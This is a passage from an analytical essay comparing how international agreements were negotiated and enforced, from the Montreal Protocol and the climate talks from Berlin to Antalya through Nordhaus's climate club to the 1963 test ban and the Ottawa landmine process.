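The protocol already contained a concession to developing countries. Those that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person could delay each control by ten years, as long as they stayed below that level. The founders thought this reasonable because developing countries had caused little of the damage and had few factories to convert.

But in the worst case, the concession would have let India and China cancel out the founders' entire cut without breaking any rule. The two countries had about 1.9 billion people in 1987. At the ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person, they could have consumed about 570,000 tonnes a year, half of the 1.14 million tonnes that UNEP estimated for the whole world in 1986. If industrialised countries accounted for 90 percent of the world total, halving their consumption would have saved about 510,000 tonnes.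 This calculation is rough, since it ignores differences in how much damage each chemical does, and both countries were far below the ceiling at the time. Still, it shows why the founders, despite accounting for most of the world's consumption, could not ignore India and China for long.

The delay did not persuade them. EBSCO's *U.N. Agreement Protects Ozone Layer*, a reference article, says both countries put off ratification because of the expected cost of switching to substitutes. A grace period postpones that cost without providing money to cover it.

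In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries would pay for the switch. They budgeted $160 million for the first three years and offered another $80 million if India and China joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

EBSCO credits the fund with persuading the developing countries that had held back. The timing supports this, but the parties also decided in London to end CFC production altogether. After that, a new CFC factory was a poor investment for any country that hoped to export, and countries outside the treaty still faced the trade ban. The money, the ban and the prospect of obsolete technology all gave countries reasons to join, and the timing alone doesn't show how much each one mattered.

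India and China did better by waiting than they would have by signing in 1987, much as models of holding out would predict. But the founders paid them in money and did not have to relax their own limits. Payment became a permanent part of the treaty. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which $360 million was new money and the rest carried over.

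### Tightening the limits by vote

Many treaties can become stricter only if each member ratifies the change. According to International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, this is also true of amendments to the Montreal Protocol, which add new chemicals and bind only the parties that ratify them. For chemicals already listed, the negotiators created a faster procedure called an adjustment. The parties must first seek consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can decide. Under the original rule, that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the listed chemicals. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties are notified.

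Each government gave up the right to refuse a stricter timetable while remaining a member. In return, no single member could delay the others, and nobody had to wait for dozens of parliaments to approve the change. The procedure kept reluctant members from falling behind, though it didn't attract new members.

Widening the treaty changed who controlled it. In London the parties replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developing and developed countries. Large consumers lost their special weight, and a majority of developing countries could now block an adjustment.

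Amendments depend on a different kind of pressure, because a member that ignores one can face the same trade restrictions as an outsider. Under the Ozone Secretariat's current text of the trade article, a state that has not accepted the controls on a chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical.

### Stricter rules for more members

The 1987 cuts soon looked too small. In late March 1989, five weeks before the parties' first meeting, UNEP was warning that the cuts might not stabilise the ozone layer. It had set up four expert panels to start the review early. The protocol requires such reviews at least every four years, so governments had a regular occasion to reconsider the limits, which they tightened repeatedly in the next few years.

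| Meeting | CFC limit for developed countries | Other controls | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level from July 1998 | Halons held at the 1986 level | 24 states and the EEC sign |
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 | More chemicals, including a common solvent | China joins a year later |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 | Halons end by 1994, and a phase-out begins for the first CFC substitutes | India has joined five months earlier |
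| Kigali, 2016 | Already phased out | Cuts of 80 to 85 percent in HFCs, a later group of substitutes | 197 parties |

Reinstein's account covers the London decisions, and EPA gives the Copenhagen dates for CFCs and halons. In five years, the parties went from promising to halve their use of CFCs over a decade to promising to end it within four years.

The Kigali Amendment was much slower. The talks took seven years, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which industry had adopted to replace the earlier chemicals. HFCs don't deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and consumption was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year. The parties agreed to several timetables. Developed countries began their cuts in 2019, and most developing countries, including China, had limits from 2024. A smaller group that includes India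 starts in 2028 and has until 2047 to reach its final cut of 85 percent.

By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. The amendment therefore achieved real restrictions with almost universal membership, but it took more than nine times as long to negotiate as the original protocol. The number of parties may not be the main reason, because cooling was spreading quickly in developing countries, which had much more to lose from limits on HFCs in 2016 than from limits on CFCs in 1987.

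A gap in the original controls has also been hard to close. The protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that governments expected production of these feedstocks to decline and only 0.5 percent to escape into the air. The researchers now project losses of 3.6 percent through 2100. Without further measures, these losses could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that the parties discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but could not agree on what to do.

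The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the projections from the 2022 scientific assessment. If countries keep their current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NOAA's full *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is due at the end of the year.

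Single years are a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was among the least severe in more than two decades, according to WMO (2026), yet the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. A NASA scientist estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the atmosphere still held as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as in 2000.

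### Favourable conditions or good design?

Other negotiators can copy this success only to the extent that it came from the treaty rather than the problem. The problem was unusually manageable. The first talks covered only eight chemicals, and almost all production was in industrialised countries. Companies such as DuPont were already developing substitutes, and those ahead stood to gain from limits that also applied to their competitors. Industry was divided, since American carmakers worried about air conditioning and the British company ICI did not yet have substitutes. But chemical companies took part in the talks, and Reinstein sometimes turned to the industry experts sitting behind him for technical answers.

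The United States also had good reason to act alone. It and some Nordic countries had banned CFCs in most aerosols before the talks began. A 1988 US government analysis estimated that the protocol's cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than a trillion dollars in benefits even if no other country took part, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States therefore had little temptation to free-ride. It might have made much of the cut anyway, in which case the treaty changed its main sponsor's behavior less than the 50 percent figure suggests.

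Militello (2019) takes a similar view in *The Battle of Montreal*, arguing that the Reagan administration used the protocol to impose a level of protection on the rest of the world that the United States already enforced at home. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) also stresses America's role, but gives more credit to its diplomacy. The government appointed its chief negotiator, Richard Benedick, more than a year before the protocol was concluded, which gave him time to prepare a common American position.

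Others give more weight to the treaty's design. IISD praises the provisions that let governments respond to new evidence through adjustments and amendments. Reinstein argues that the promise of a 50 percent cut signalled to companies that they had to get the substitutes working, which then made a complete phase-out possible. If he is right, the substitutes were partly a result of the treaty, and a negotiator who waits for substitutes before proposing limits may wait too long.

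The favourable conditions explain the quick agreement of 1987 better than they explain what came afterwards. India and China had no company like DuPont with a replacement to sell, and they expected the switch to cost them money, so they joined only after the founders had offered to pay. The trade ban's effect, however, depended on the favourable conditions as well as the treaty's design, because the ban could hurt outsiders only if the members controlled most of the market.

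The Kigali Amendment is the closest thing to a test of the treaty's design on a different problem. The parties used the same institutions to limit HFCs, which do not deplete ozone, and most of them ratified the amendment. But substitutes already existed for many uses of HFCs, and the availability of substitutes had also helped in 1987.

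## Climate talks: near-universal consensus and the attempts at smaller groups

Governments signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. It has about as many members as the ozone treaty, and they meet once a year in a Conference of the Parties, or COP. In more than thirty years they have never agreed on a voting rule, so they make most decisions by consensus. Members of the ozone treaty, by contrast, can outvote a reluctant government when they tighten the treaty's limits.

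### The voting rule nobody adopted

The convention required the first COP, held in Berlin in 1995, to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus. The draft rules were ordinary by UN standards, and rule 42 allowed two thirds of the parties to decide as a last resort if efforts to reach consensus failed. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, describes how Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters turned this into a major dispute by insisting on consensus for all matters of substance. American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel and car companies advised them, and openly passed notes to delegates in the hall until the chairman barred anyone without a government badge. The exporters had an obvious use for a veto because Germany and the small island states had already drafted protocols with binding emission targets.

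Rich countries also wanted to be able to block decisions, but only on finance. The United States and France insisted on consensus for financial decisions, in which recipients would always outnumber donors. The exporters then proposed a three-quarters vote on everything, including finance, which they knew the donors would refuse. Delegates in Berlin reached no agreement and decided to apply all the draft rules except rule 42, as they still do. A guide for presiding officers from the convention's secretariat (UNFCCC, 2017) repeats the exception.

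Any government that wants to keep its veto can therefore block an attempt to remove it. In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico tried to get around this by proposing a voting rule as an amendment to the convention itself, which three quarters of the parties can amend. But each government would have had to ratify the change, so some members could have ended up subject to voting and others not. The proposal never won enough support.

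The parties have no agreed definition of consensus. Depledge notes that chairs adopted both the convention and the Berlin decision, which launched the next round of talks, over the objections of several governments, mainly oil exporters. Whether objections block a decision has depended on how many governments object, which ones they are, and whether the chair is willing to ignore them.

### Kyoto: binding targets for a few

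The next round produced the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, 32 months after Berlin. The ozone talks had taken almost as long with far fewer countries. Kyoto wasn't especially slow, even though it required consensus among nearly all the world's governments. This was largely because the Berlin mandate had already exempted developing countries from new commitments, so most of the governments that could have blocked the text had no targets to meet.

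Industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions by an average of 5.2 percent below 1990 levels in the years 2008–2012, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009). Each had its own binding target, and some were stricter than others. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, although its emissions had fallen by roughly a third since the Soviet economy collapsed. This left it with surplus allowances, and delegates were still arguing over what to do with such allowances in 2009, twelve years after the agreement.

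The protocol then took more than seven years to enter into force. Its critical mass clause required ratification by industrialised countries that together had produced 55 percent of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had helped design the protocol but never ratified it, so the others could not meet the threshold without Russia, which did not ratify until 2004.

By 2009 the Kyoto Protocol had 190 parties, but most of them had no emissions target. Canada, which did have one, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. In a lecture reported in IIASA's *A new model for climate treaties* (2014), the economist William Nordhaus said countries had dropped out as soon as cutting emissions became costly and that "there were no penalties for dropping out."

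### Copenhagen: two years of talks and one day

Kyoto's targets covered neither the United States nor any large developing country. In December 2007 governments set the Copenhagen COP of December 2009 as the deadline for a broader agreement. By then the main negotiating text was nearly 200 pages long, with thousands of brackets marking disagreements.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin covered the conference daily. On the opening morning, Papua New Guinea asked for two-thirds voting, arguing that consensus led to the lowest common denominator. The request itself needed consensus and failed. A leaked draft by the Danish hosts then made many developing countries suspicious. On 14 December, African and other developing countries called for a halt to most of the talks to protest ministers' neglect of the Kyoto targets.

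On Wednesday 16 December, with three days left, the Danes announced that they would present compromise texts of their own. Delegates objected that only texts written by the parties should count, and they spent the day discussing how to proceed. A plenary scheduled for 1 p.m. began at 10 p.m., when a vice-president explained that the president was "consulting on how to conduct consultations." The next day, delegates went back to their own texts and split into drafting groups. They argued late into the night over whether a smaller group should take on the hardest questions. At 3 a.m. on Friday, most drafting groups had made little progress.

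About 115 heads of state and government had arrived by then. On Friday, leaders from about two dozen countries worked on a new text that did not build on either of the official drafts. Nobody kept an official list of participants. Venezuela counted 25 countries and the United States about 30. Besides the large powers, the group included Grenada, speaking for the small islands, Lesotho for the least developed countries, and Algeria for the African Group.

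But according to Andersen's *»Brokenhagen«*, even this group failed to settle the text. China sent only an official to its talks, and President Obama later reached an understanding with Premier Wen Jiabao. Grist (2009) reports that Obama worked out the terms in a series of meetings with Wen and the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. The five governments thus reached a deal in a day, after more than 190 had failed to reach one in two years.

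Negotiators reached the Copenhagen Accord partly by leaving out the hardest issues. It set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C, but no date for emissions to peak and no binding cuts. Each country would instead write its own pledge into a blank table by the end of January. Developed countries promised close to $30 billion in aid for 2010–2012 and set a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020. Still, according to C2ES's *15th Session of the Conference of the Parties*, this was the first time all the major economies, including China, would make explicit emission pledges.

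Obama announced the deal to the press and flew home, and many delegates first learned of it online. At three on Saturday morning, the Danish prime minister presented it to the plenary and gave governments an hour to consider it. Bolivia protested at having sixty minutes to decide on the lives of millions, and Tuvalu called it disrespectful to announce a deal before the conference had seen it. Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan also objected. All the developed countries and most developing ones wanted to adopt the text, as did the representatives of the small islands, the least developed countries and the African Group, but the six objections were enough to block it. After a night of argument, the conference agreed only to "take note" of the accord and to let willing countries add their names, which left the legal basis for the promised money uncertain.

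Khor, in *Copenhagen climate summit ends in discord*, blames the discord on the secretive leaders' meeting, which many developing countries considered undemocratic. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the vast majority found the process representative enough. Both accounts can be right, because under consensus even the few governments most likely to resent a procedure have to accept it. Substance also mattered, since Bolivia wanted to limit warming to 1°C and changing who attended the meeting would not have achieved that.

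### Cancún: the same substance a year later

The Belfer Center records that more than 120 countries, including all the major economies, later associated themselves with the accord. In December 2010 the next COP, in Cancún, wrote the accord's mitigation provisions into formal UN decisions, according to The Hindu's *Mix of optimism, consensus and compromise at Cancun*. These decisions also created a Green Climate Fund and covered forests, technology and adaptation.

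Bolivia objected again, this time alone. Its ambassador argued that there was no consensus if any country explicitly objected. The conference president, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, replied that consensus did not mean unanimity and did not give any single government a veto. According to the Third World Network, an advocacy group, the American envoy suggested that the practice had always been "general agreement rather than consensus". Espinosa declared the decisions adopted, and delegates gave the outcome a standing ovation.

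Five of the six governments that had blocked the accord in Copenhagen allowed much of its content to be adopted in Cancún a year later. Mexico's effort to bring every delegation into the process probably helped. But the later text also offered more, and a government that held out in 2010 was resisting something that most of the world had already joined. Comparing the two conferences therefore doesn't show how much the procedure alone mattered. It does show that a small group inside a broad institution can write a text quickly without being able to give it legal effect, since the leaders wrote theirs in a day but its formal acceptance took a year.

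The accord also expanded easily, from about two dozen countries to more than 120. It didn't have to be weakened to attract them, and there was little to weaken, because each newcomer chose its own pledge. Unlike the founders of the ozone treaty, the countries that drafted the accord had removed the common limits before inviting others to join.

### Paris: breadth through self-set pledges

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 is a treaty based on pledges that countries set for themselves. Governments had agreed on the mandate for the talks in Durban four years earlier. The talks began badly in 2012 with a dispute over who should chair them, which ended only after a South African ambassador threatened to call a vote. Depledge recalls that in the closing minutes in Paris, the French president of the conference declared the agreement adopted without acknowledging Nicaragua's request to speak.

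Each party to Paris must submit a pledge and update it every five years, but has no legal duty to fulfil it. This is much less demanding on paper than a Kyoto target, and a government can pledge what it already expects to do. In return, nearly every country takes part, including the large developing economies that Kyoto exempted. The agreement entered into force in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption. Kyoto took almost ten years from mandate to entry into force, and Paris took about five.

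In practice, the two treaties differ less in depth than they do on paper. Nordhaus argues in *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (Foreign Affairs, 2020) that both rest on voluntary arrangements and so invite free-riding. Governments were bound by their Kyoto targets only as long as they chose to be.

Undemanding terms haven't kept every country in, either. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Biden reversed the first exit within months, in early 2021, and the second took effect on 27 January 2026. A separate withdrawal from the climate convention itself is due to take effect in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin both. The US government sent no delegation to the November 2026 COP in Antalya,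 Turkey. Volcovici's *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (2026) reports that American lawmakers and governors went anyway and promised a return "with humility". No other country has followed the United States out of Paris, but members lose nothing by staying, so their continued membership is weak evidence of commitment.

### Would a vote have helped?

The Antalya conference was the longest COP in history but failed to adopt its main text. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected the "Antalya pact" because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or raising climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for the Third World Network in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* and relying partly on unnamed sources, instead blame the EU for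 insisting on language that more than 100 developing countries did not support. On either account, the governments that used the veto in Antalya wanted a stronger text, whereas the oil exporters had wanted the veto so that they could block one.

This complicates a popular proposal to change the voting rules. Climate Home News' *To reform climate COPs, we should start with the voting rules* recommends letting seven eighths of countries decide, or separate majorities of developed and developing countries, and predicts that this would produce much stronger language. A seven-eighths rule would have allowed the Copenhagen Accord to be adopted, since blocking it would have taken about 25 countries and only six objected.

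A seven-eighths voting rule would not have changed the outcome in Antalya. Goodfellow (2026), in *The Pacific COP that wasn't*, names the objectors as the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Panama, Belize, Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands. Counting each EU member separately, that is 33 countries, enough to block a seven-eighths vote. A two-thirds rule would have let the others adopt the pact over their objections, but without the words on fossil fuels. If Chatterjee and Kung's count is right, a text with those words would have failed under either rule. Voting can keep a handful of governments from blocking everyone else, but it can't produce a strong text when half the world opposes one.

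### Nordhaus's climate club

A smaller group could avoid the COP's vetoes, but it would still face free-riding. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposes to counter this by making normal access to members' markets a benefit of membership. Members would agree on a minimum price for emitting carbon dioxide, such as $25 a ton, which each could reach through a tax or tradable permits. They would charge a uniform tariff, perhaps 2 percent, on all imports from non-members.

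The tariff would cover all goods, unlike the ozone treaty's trade ban. Nordhaus proposes this because he wants to influence whether governments join, and because a duty based on the carbon in traded goods would miss most emissions. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so such a duty would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

He tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions, including the United States, the EU, China and India. Each region joins if joining raises its own income, counting the cost of cutting emissions, the climate damage it avoids and the effects on trade. For each of 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff, the model searches for a set of members that no region or group of regions would want to change.

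The tariff gives the United States, for example, a reason to join. If the price is $25 and the other high-income countries have joined, the United States without a tariff gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and benefiting from the others' cuts, and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4 percent tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining.

No region joins at any carbon price if the tariff is zero. When Nordhaus started the model with Kyoto's industrialised members and no tariff, the group fell apart every time. With a tariff, membership depends heavily on the price:

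| Carbon price per ton | Tariff | Regions that join, out of 15 | Cut in world emissions if all join |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 1% | 9 | 18% |
| $25 | 3% | 15 | 18% |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with no stable group | 36% |
| $50 | 6% | 13 | 36% |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with no stable group | 72% |
| $100 | 10% | Fewer than 15 | 72% |

A higher carbon price makes membership much more expensive, while the cost of the tariff on nonmembers stays the same. At $100 a ton, most regions would rather pay the tariff, and with so few members, it applies to little of their trade. The club therefore works best for moderate cuts. Nordhaus's central estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide was about $24, but he cites others as high as $100. If the higher estimates are closer to the truth, a club whose carbon price matched the damage would attract few members.

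### Retaliation, trade law and fairness

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and his results depend on this assumption more than they first appear to. The United States gains $35.5 billion overall inside the club, less than the $36.7 billion it earns from the tariffs it charges outsiders. It earns this much because a large importer can push down the prices that foreign sellers receive. Without the tariff gain, it would still prefer to join, but by only $7.4 billion a year instead of $44.1 billion, so retaliation that cost it more than $7.4 billion would be enough to keep it out.

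The tariff would also break existing trade law, as Nordhaus acknowledges. He suggests "climate amendments" that would permit it and forbid retaliation. But a change to the WTO's basic rule against discriminating between members takes effect only if every member accepts it, and members have struggled to agree on much smaller changes. The club would avoid a veto in the climate talks, but any WTO member could block the amendment it needs. Its founders could impose the tariff anyway, though that would make retaliation more likely.

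The third objection is that a single carbon price applies equally to countries with very different incomes and histories. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest until they reach middle income, but this doesn't help a middle-income country that depends on coal. In his model, South Africa joins in only 45 percent of the cases with a tariff, compared with 88 percent for Canada. South Africa is also one of the few regions that often end up worse off than with no club. It would prefer a price of $9 a ton, China $14 and the EU $38, so even agreeing on the price would be hard. Developing countries already complain about the EU's carbon border charge, which covers far fewer goods than Nordhaus's tariff. They did so again in Antalya, according to Chatterjee and Kung.

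Nordhaus presents the club as an extended example, not a draft treaty. He warns that tying climate policy to trade could damage an open trading system that took decades to build.

### The small groups that governments actually formed

Governments have formed small climate groups, but without the penalty. The Major Economies Forum, which the United States convened in 2009, had the members a decisive group needs, with 17 large economies including China and India. Its leaders recognised the 2°C limit in July 2009, five months before the Copenhagen Accord adopted it, and a forum meeting in 2021 helped to launch a voluntary pledge on methane. The forum has never set binding limits, and its activity has depended on who is US president.

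The Climate Club that the G7 founded in December 2022 used Nordhaus's name but little of his design. Germany, which held the G7 chair, invited any state with ambitious climate policies to join, according to Reuters' *G7 establishes Climate Club to support green transition*. Informed Comment (2022) describes plans to compare countries' climate measures, clean up heavy industry and form partnerships with poorer countries. The club set neither a common carbon price nor a tariff on outsiders. Mining Technology noted at the time that the club's immediate aims seemed much more limited than the leaders' language suggested. The club had 36 members when it opened fully a year later, which is unsurprising for an open club with no dues. But members could do almost everything it asked without changing their emissions.

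The G7 itself has since lost interest in climate change. Its environment ministers met in April 2026, and the documents they agreed on did not mention the subject, according to the G7 Research Group. A group this small can act quickly, but a change of government in one member country can be enough to take a subject off the agenda.

Larger voluntary coalitions have partly filled the gap. In Antalya, about 80 countries set a shared target of meeting 35 percent of final energy use with electricity by 2035. They did so outside the formal negotiations, where no country could veto it. Carbon Brief also describes growing coalitions behind "roadmaps" for moving away from fossil fuels. These groups can start work without waiting for Saudi Arabia or the United States, but they cannot make members keep their promises. IEA's *Gap between ambition and progress underscores need for stronger, targeted international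 collaboration* (2026) finds that many countries remain committed to such cooperation but still struggle to turn it into results.

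## Two fast arms treaties: the 1963 test ban and the 1997 landmine ban

The climate coalitions outside the COP rely on voluntary promises, but governments have sometimes left a deadlocked negotiation and written a binding treaty elsewhere. In July 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain met in Moscow and agreed within ten days to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister challenged other governments to sign a ban on antipersonnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or disturbs them. Fourteen months later, 122 countries signed the ban.

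A few rival states, whose conduct decided the outcome, negotiated the 1963 test ban. A large group of like-minded states negotiated the 1997 landmine ban without the biggest military powers. The 1996 comprehensive nuclear test ban, negotiated the usual way in a standing forum, is a useful comparison for both.

| | 1963 partial test ban | 1996 comprehensive test ban | 1997 landmine ban |
|---|---|---|---|
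| Negotiators | Three nuclear powers | The 61-member Conference on Disarmament | About 90 states that had endorsed a ban |
| Decision rule | Agreement of all three | Consensus, then a General Assembly vote | Two-thirds vote if needed |
| Time to agree on a text | 10 days, after years of failed talks | 32 months | Less than 12 months |
| Ratifications required | The three authors | 44 named states | Any 40 states |
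| Wait from signing to entry into force | 2 months | 30 years so far | 15 months |

### Ten days in Moscow after years of failure

The Soviet Union included an end to nuclear tests in a disarmament proposal in May 1955, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Formal talks among the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States opened in Geneva in October 1958 and made some early progress. Britain and the United States soon stopped insisting that a test ban be part of a complete disarmament agreement, according to a chronology in Time. All three governments paused their tests during the talks, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed. In 1962 a committee of eighteen nations took up the subject but made no further progress.

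The main obstacle was inspection. A test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can detect from far away. A small underground test mainly produces a tremor, which the seismographs of the time could not always distinguish from an earthquake. An American participant told ADST (2016) that his government would not accept any plan without on-site inspections to check a suspicious "wiggle" on the seismograph. Soviet leaders saw foreign inspectors as potential spies. They eventually offered two or three inspections a year, while the Americans came down to seven. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* reports that this argument over numbers blocked progress until the spring of 1963.

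On 2 July 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected any inspections but offered to accept a ban that left out underground tests. The Moscow talks opened on 15 July. The State Department's *338. Editorial Note*, a published diplomatic record, includes the first day's report from the American envoy, Averell Harriman. He and his British colleague saw no point in arguing about inspections. They stated for the record that they preferred a comprehensive ban but were ready to accept a limited one as a first step. The three governments initialled the treaty on 25 July.

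The ten days are weak evidence that three states can bargain quickly, because the same three had failed for almost five years. They succeeded after they dropped underground tests, the part of the problem that required inspections. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both sides. The small number of parties did make it easier to narrow the subject, since the three needed nobody else's consent. Supporters of two-power talks on AI hope for a similar advantage.

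### A hundred signatures and two refusals

The three powers opened the treaty to all countries on 8 August, and about a hundred had signed by the time it took effect on 10 October. Most signatories had no nuclear weapons programme, so they gave up little and could expect less fallout. Only the three powers had to ratify the treaty before it took effect, so no other country could delay it.

France and China refused to sign the 1963 test ban. The United States and the Soviet Union had already tested hundreds of weapons and could continue underground, but France had held its first test only in 1960, and China was still preparing for its first, held in October 1964. President de Gaulle saw no reason to accept limits while the superpowers kept their arsenals. The Chinese government called the treaty a fraud that protected a nuclear monopoly. The two countries carried out more than 60 atmospheric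 tests after 1963. France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974 and China in 1980, but neither ever joined the treaty.

The countries that negotiated the test ban kept testing underground. EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes that underground testing increased after 1963, and the National Security Archive argues that the treaty contributed to the arms race by making such tests routine. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, agrees that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers but thinks it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. India, a member since 1963, tested a nuclear device underground in 1974 without breaking the treaty.

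The 1963 test ban ended most fallout from tests by the three countries that negotiated it, but left their weapons programmes largely intact. This probably helps explain why none of them has withdrawn in 63 years.

An amendment to the test ban needs the support of a majority that includes all three original parties, so each of them has a permanent veto over any change, whether it would weaken or strengthen the treaty. In January 1991, members without nuclear weapons used a special conference to seek a ban on underground tests as well, but the United States and Britain opposed it and the treaty stayed as it was. Members of the ozone treaty, by contrast, can tighten its limits by vote.

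### The comprehensive ban and its list of 44

Negotiators returned to the question of banning underground tests in 1994, after the Cold War. The Peace and Health Blog credits much of their progress to the indefinite extension in 1995 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. China and France strained the talks by announcing that they needed to carry out more tests first. India blocked consensus, and the General Assembly then adopted the text by vote. President Clinton signed it on 24 September 1996 with the pen Kennedy had used to sign the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

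The 44 states that must ratify are those that took part in the final talks and had nuclear reactors. Britain, China and Russia wanted the list to include India, Pakistan and Israel because they did not want to give up testing while those three could still test. The founders of the ozone treaty had a similar worry about acting alone, but dealt with it without naming any country.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) still needs ratification by nine of the 44 listed states before it can take effect. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), but it is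 not one of the 44, so the treaty is no closer to taking effect.

Until the treaty is in force, members cannot request the on-site inspections it provides for, which negotiators had failed to agree on before 1963. A worldwide network of sensors already operates, although The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that it is short of money. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. President Trump also accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny.

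Still, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have announced nuclear tests since 1996, and North Korea's last was in 2017. The treaty may be part of the reason, but the United States and Russia had stopped testing before the negotiations began. Governments can evidently keep to a rule that is not yet in force, though they can also abandon it more easily than one that is.

### The weak landmine protocol of 1996

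Governments first tried to deal with landmines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. Its members decide by consensus. They spent months revising their protocol on mines, but Russia, China, India, Pakistan and others that relied on mines would not accept a ban.

The protocol they adopted on 3 May 1996 extended the rules to civil wars and required antipersonnel mines to contain enough metal for detectors to find them. But armies could go on laying mines, and governments could postpone some of the new requirements for nine years. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, recall "widespread dismay" at the outcome. More than 40 governments already favoured a complete ban, but under consensus they could do no more than the least willing members would allow. (Talks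 on autonomous weapons later began under the same convention and the same rule.)

### Ottawa: choosing participants by willingness

Canada invited the governments that wanted a ban to a strategy conference in Ottawa that October. Fifty states took part and another 24 observed. In his closing speech, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised most of them by asking them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a finished treaty.

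The General Assembly endorsed the general aim in December by 155 votes to none, with 10 abstentions, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Ottawa Process*. Far fewer governments were ready for a ban than the vote suggested. The resolution called for an agreement "as soon as possible" but didn't specify a deadline or forum. The United States sponsored it but then proposed negotiating in the Conference on Disarmament, which operates by consensus.

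Austria wrote the drafts and revised them between meetings. A Bulgarian government history describes a disagreement over verification at an expert meeting in Bonn in April 1997. Some governments thought the ban would be ineffective without detailed checks, while others considered it mainly a humanitarian agreement and cared most about a clear prohibition. The second group largely prevailed. Members report every year on their stocks and minefields and can ask each other about suspected breaches, but there are no routine inspections. Both fast treaties avoided a long fight over verification, the first because the three powers banned only tests they could detect from afar, and the second because governments accepted a ban they could not fully verify.

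The next step was to choose the negotiators. In June 1997, 154 countries attended a conference in Brussels, and 97 signed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*. Only countries that signed could take part fully in the final negotiations, while others could watch but not vote. Governments therefore selected themselves by accepting the aim in advance, so Canada and its partners did not have to decide which countries were important enough to invite.

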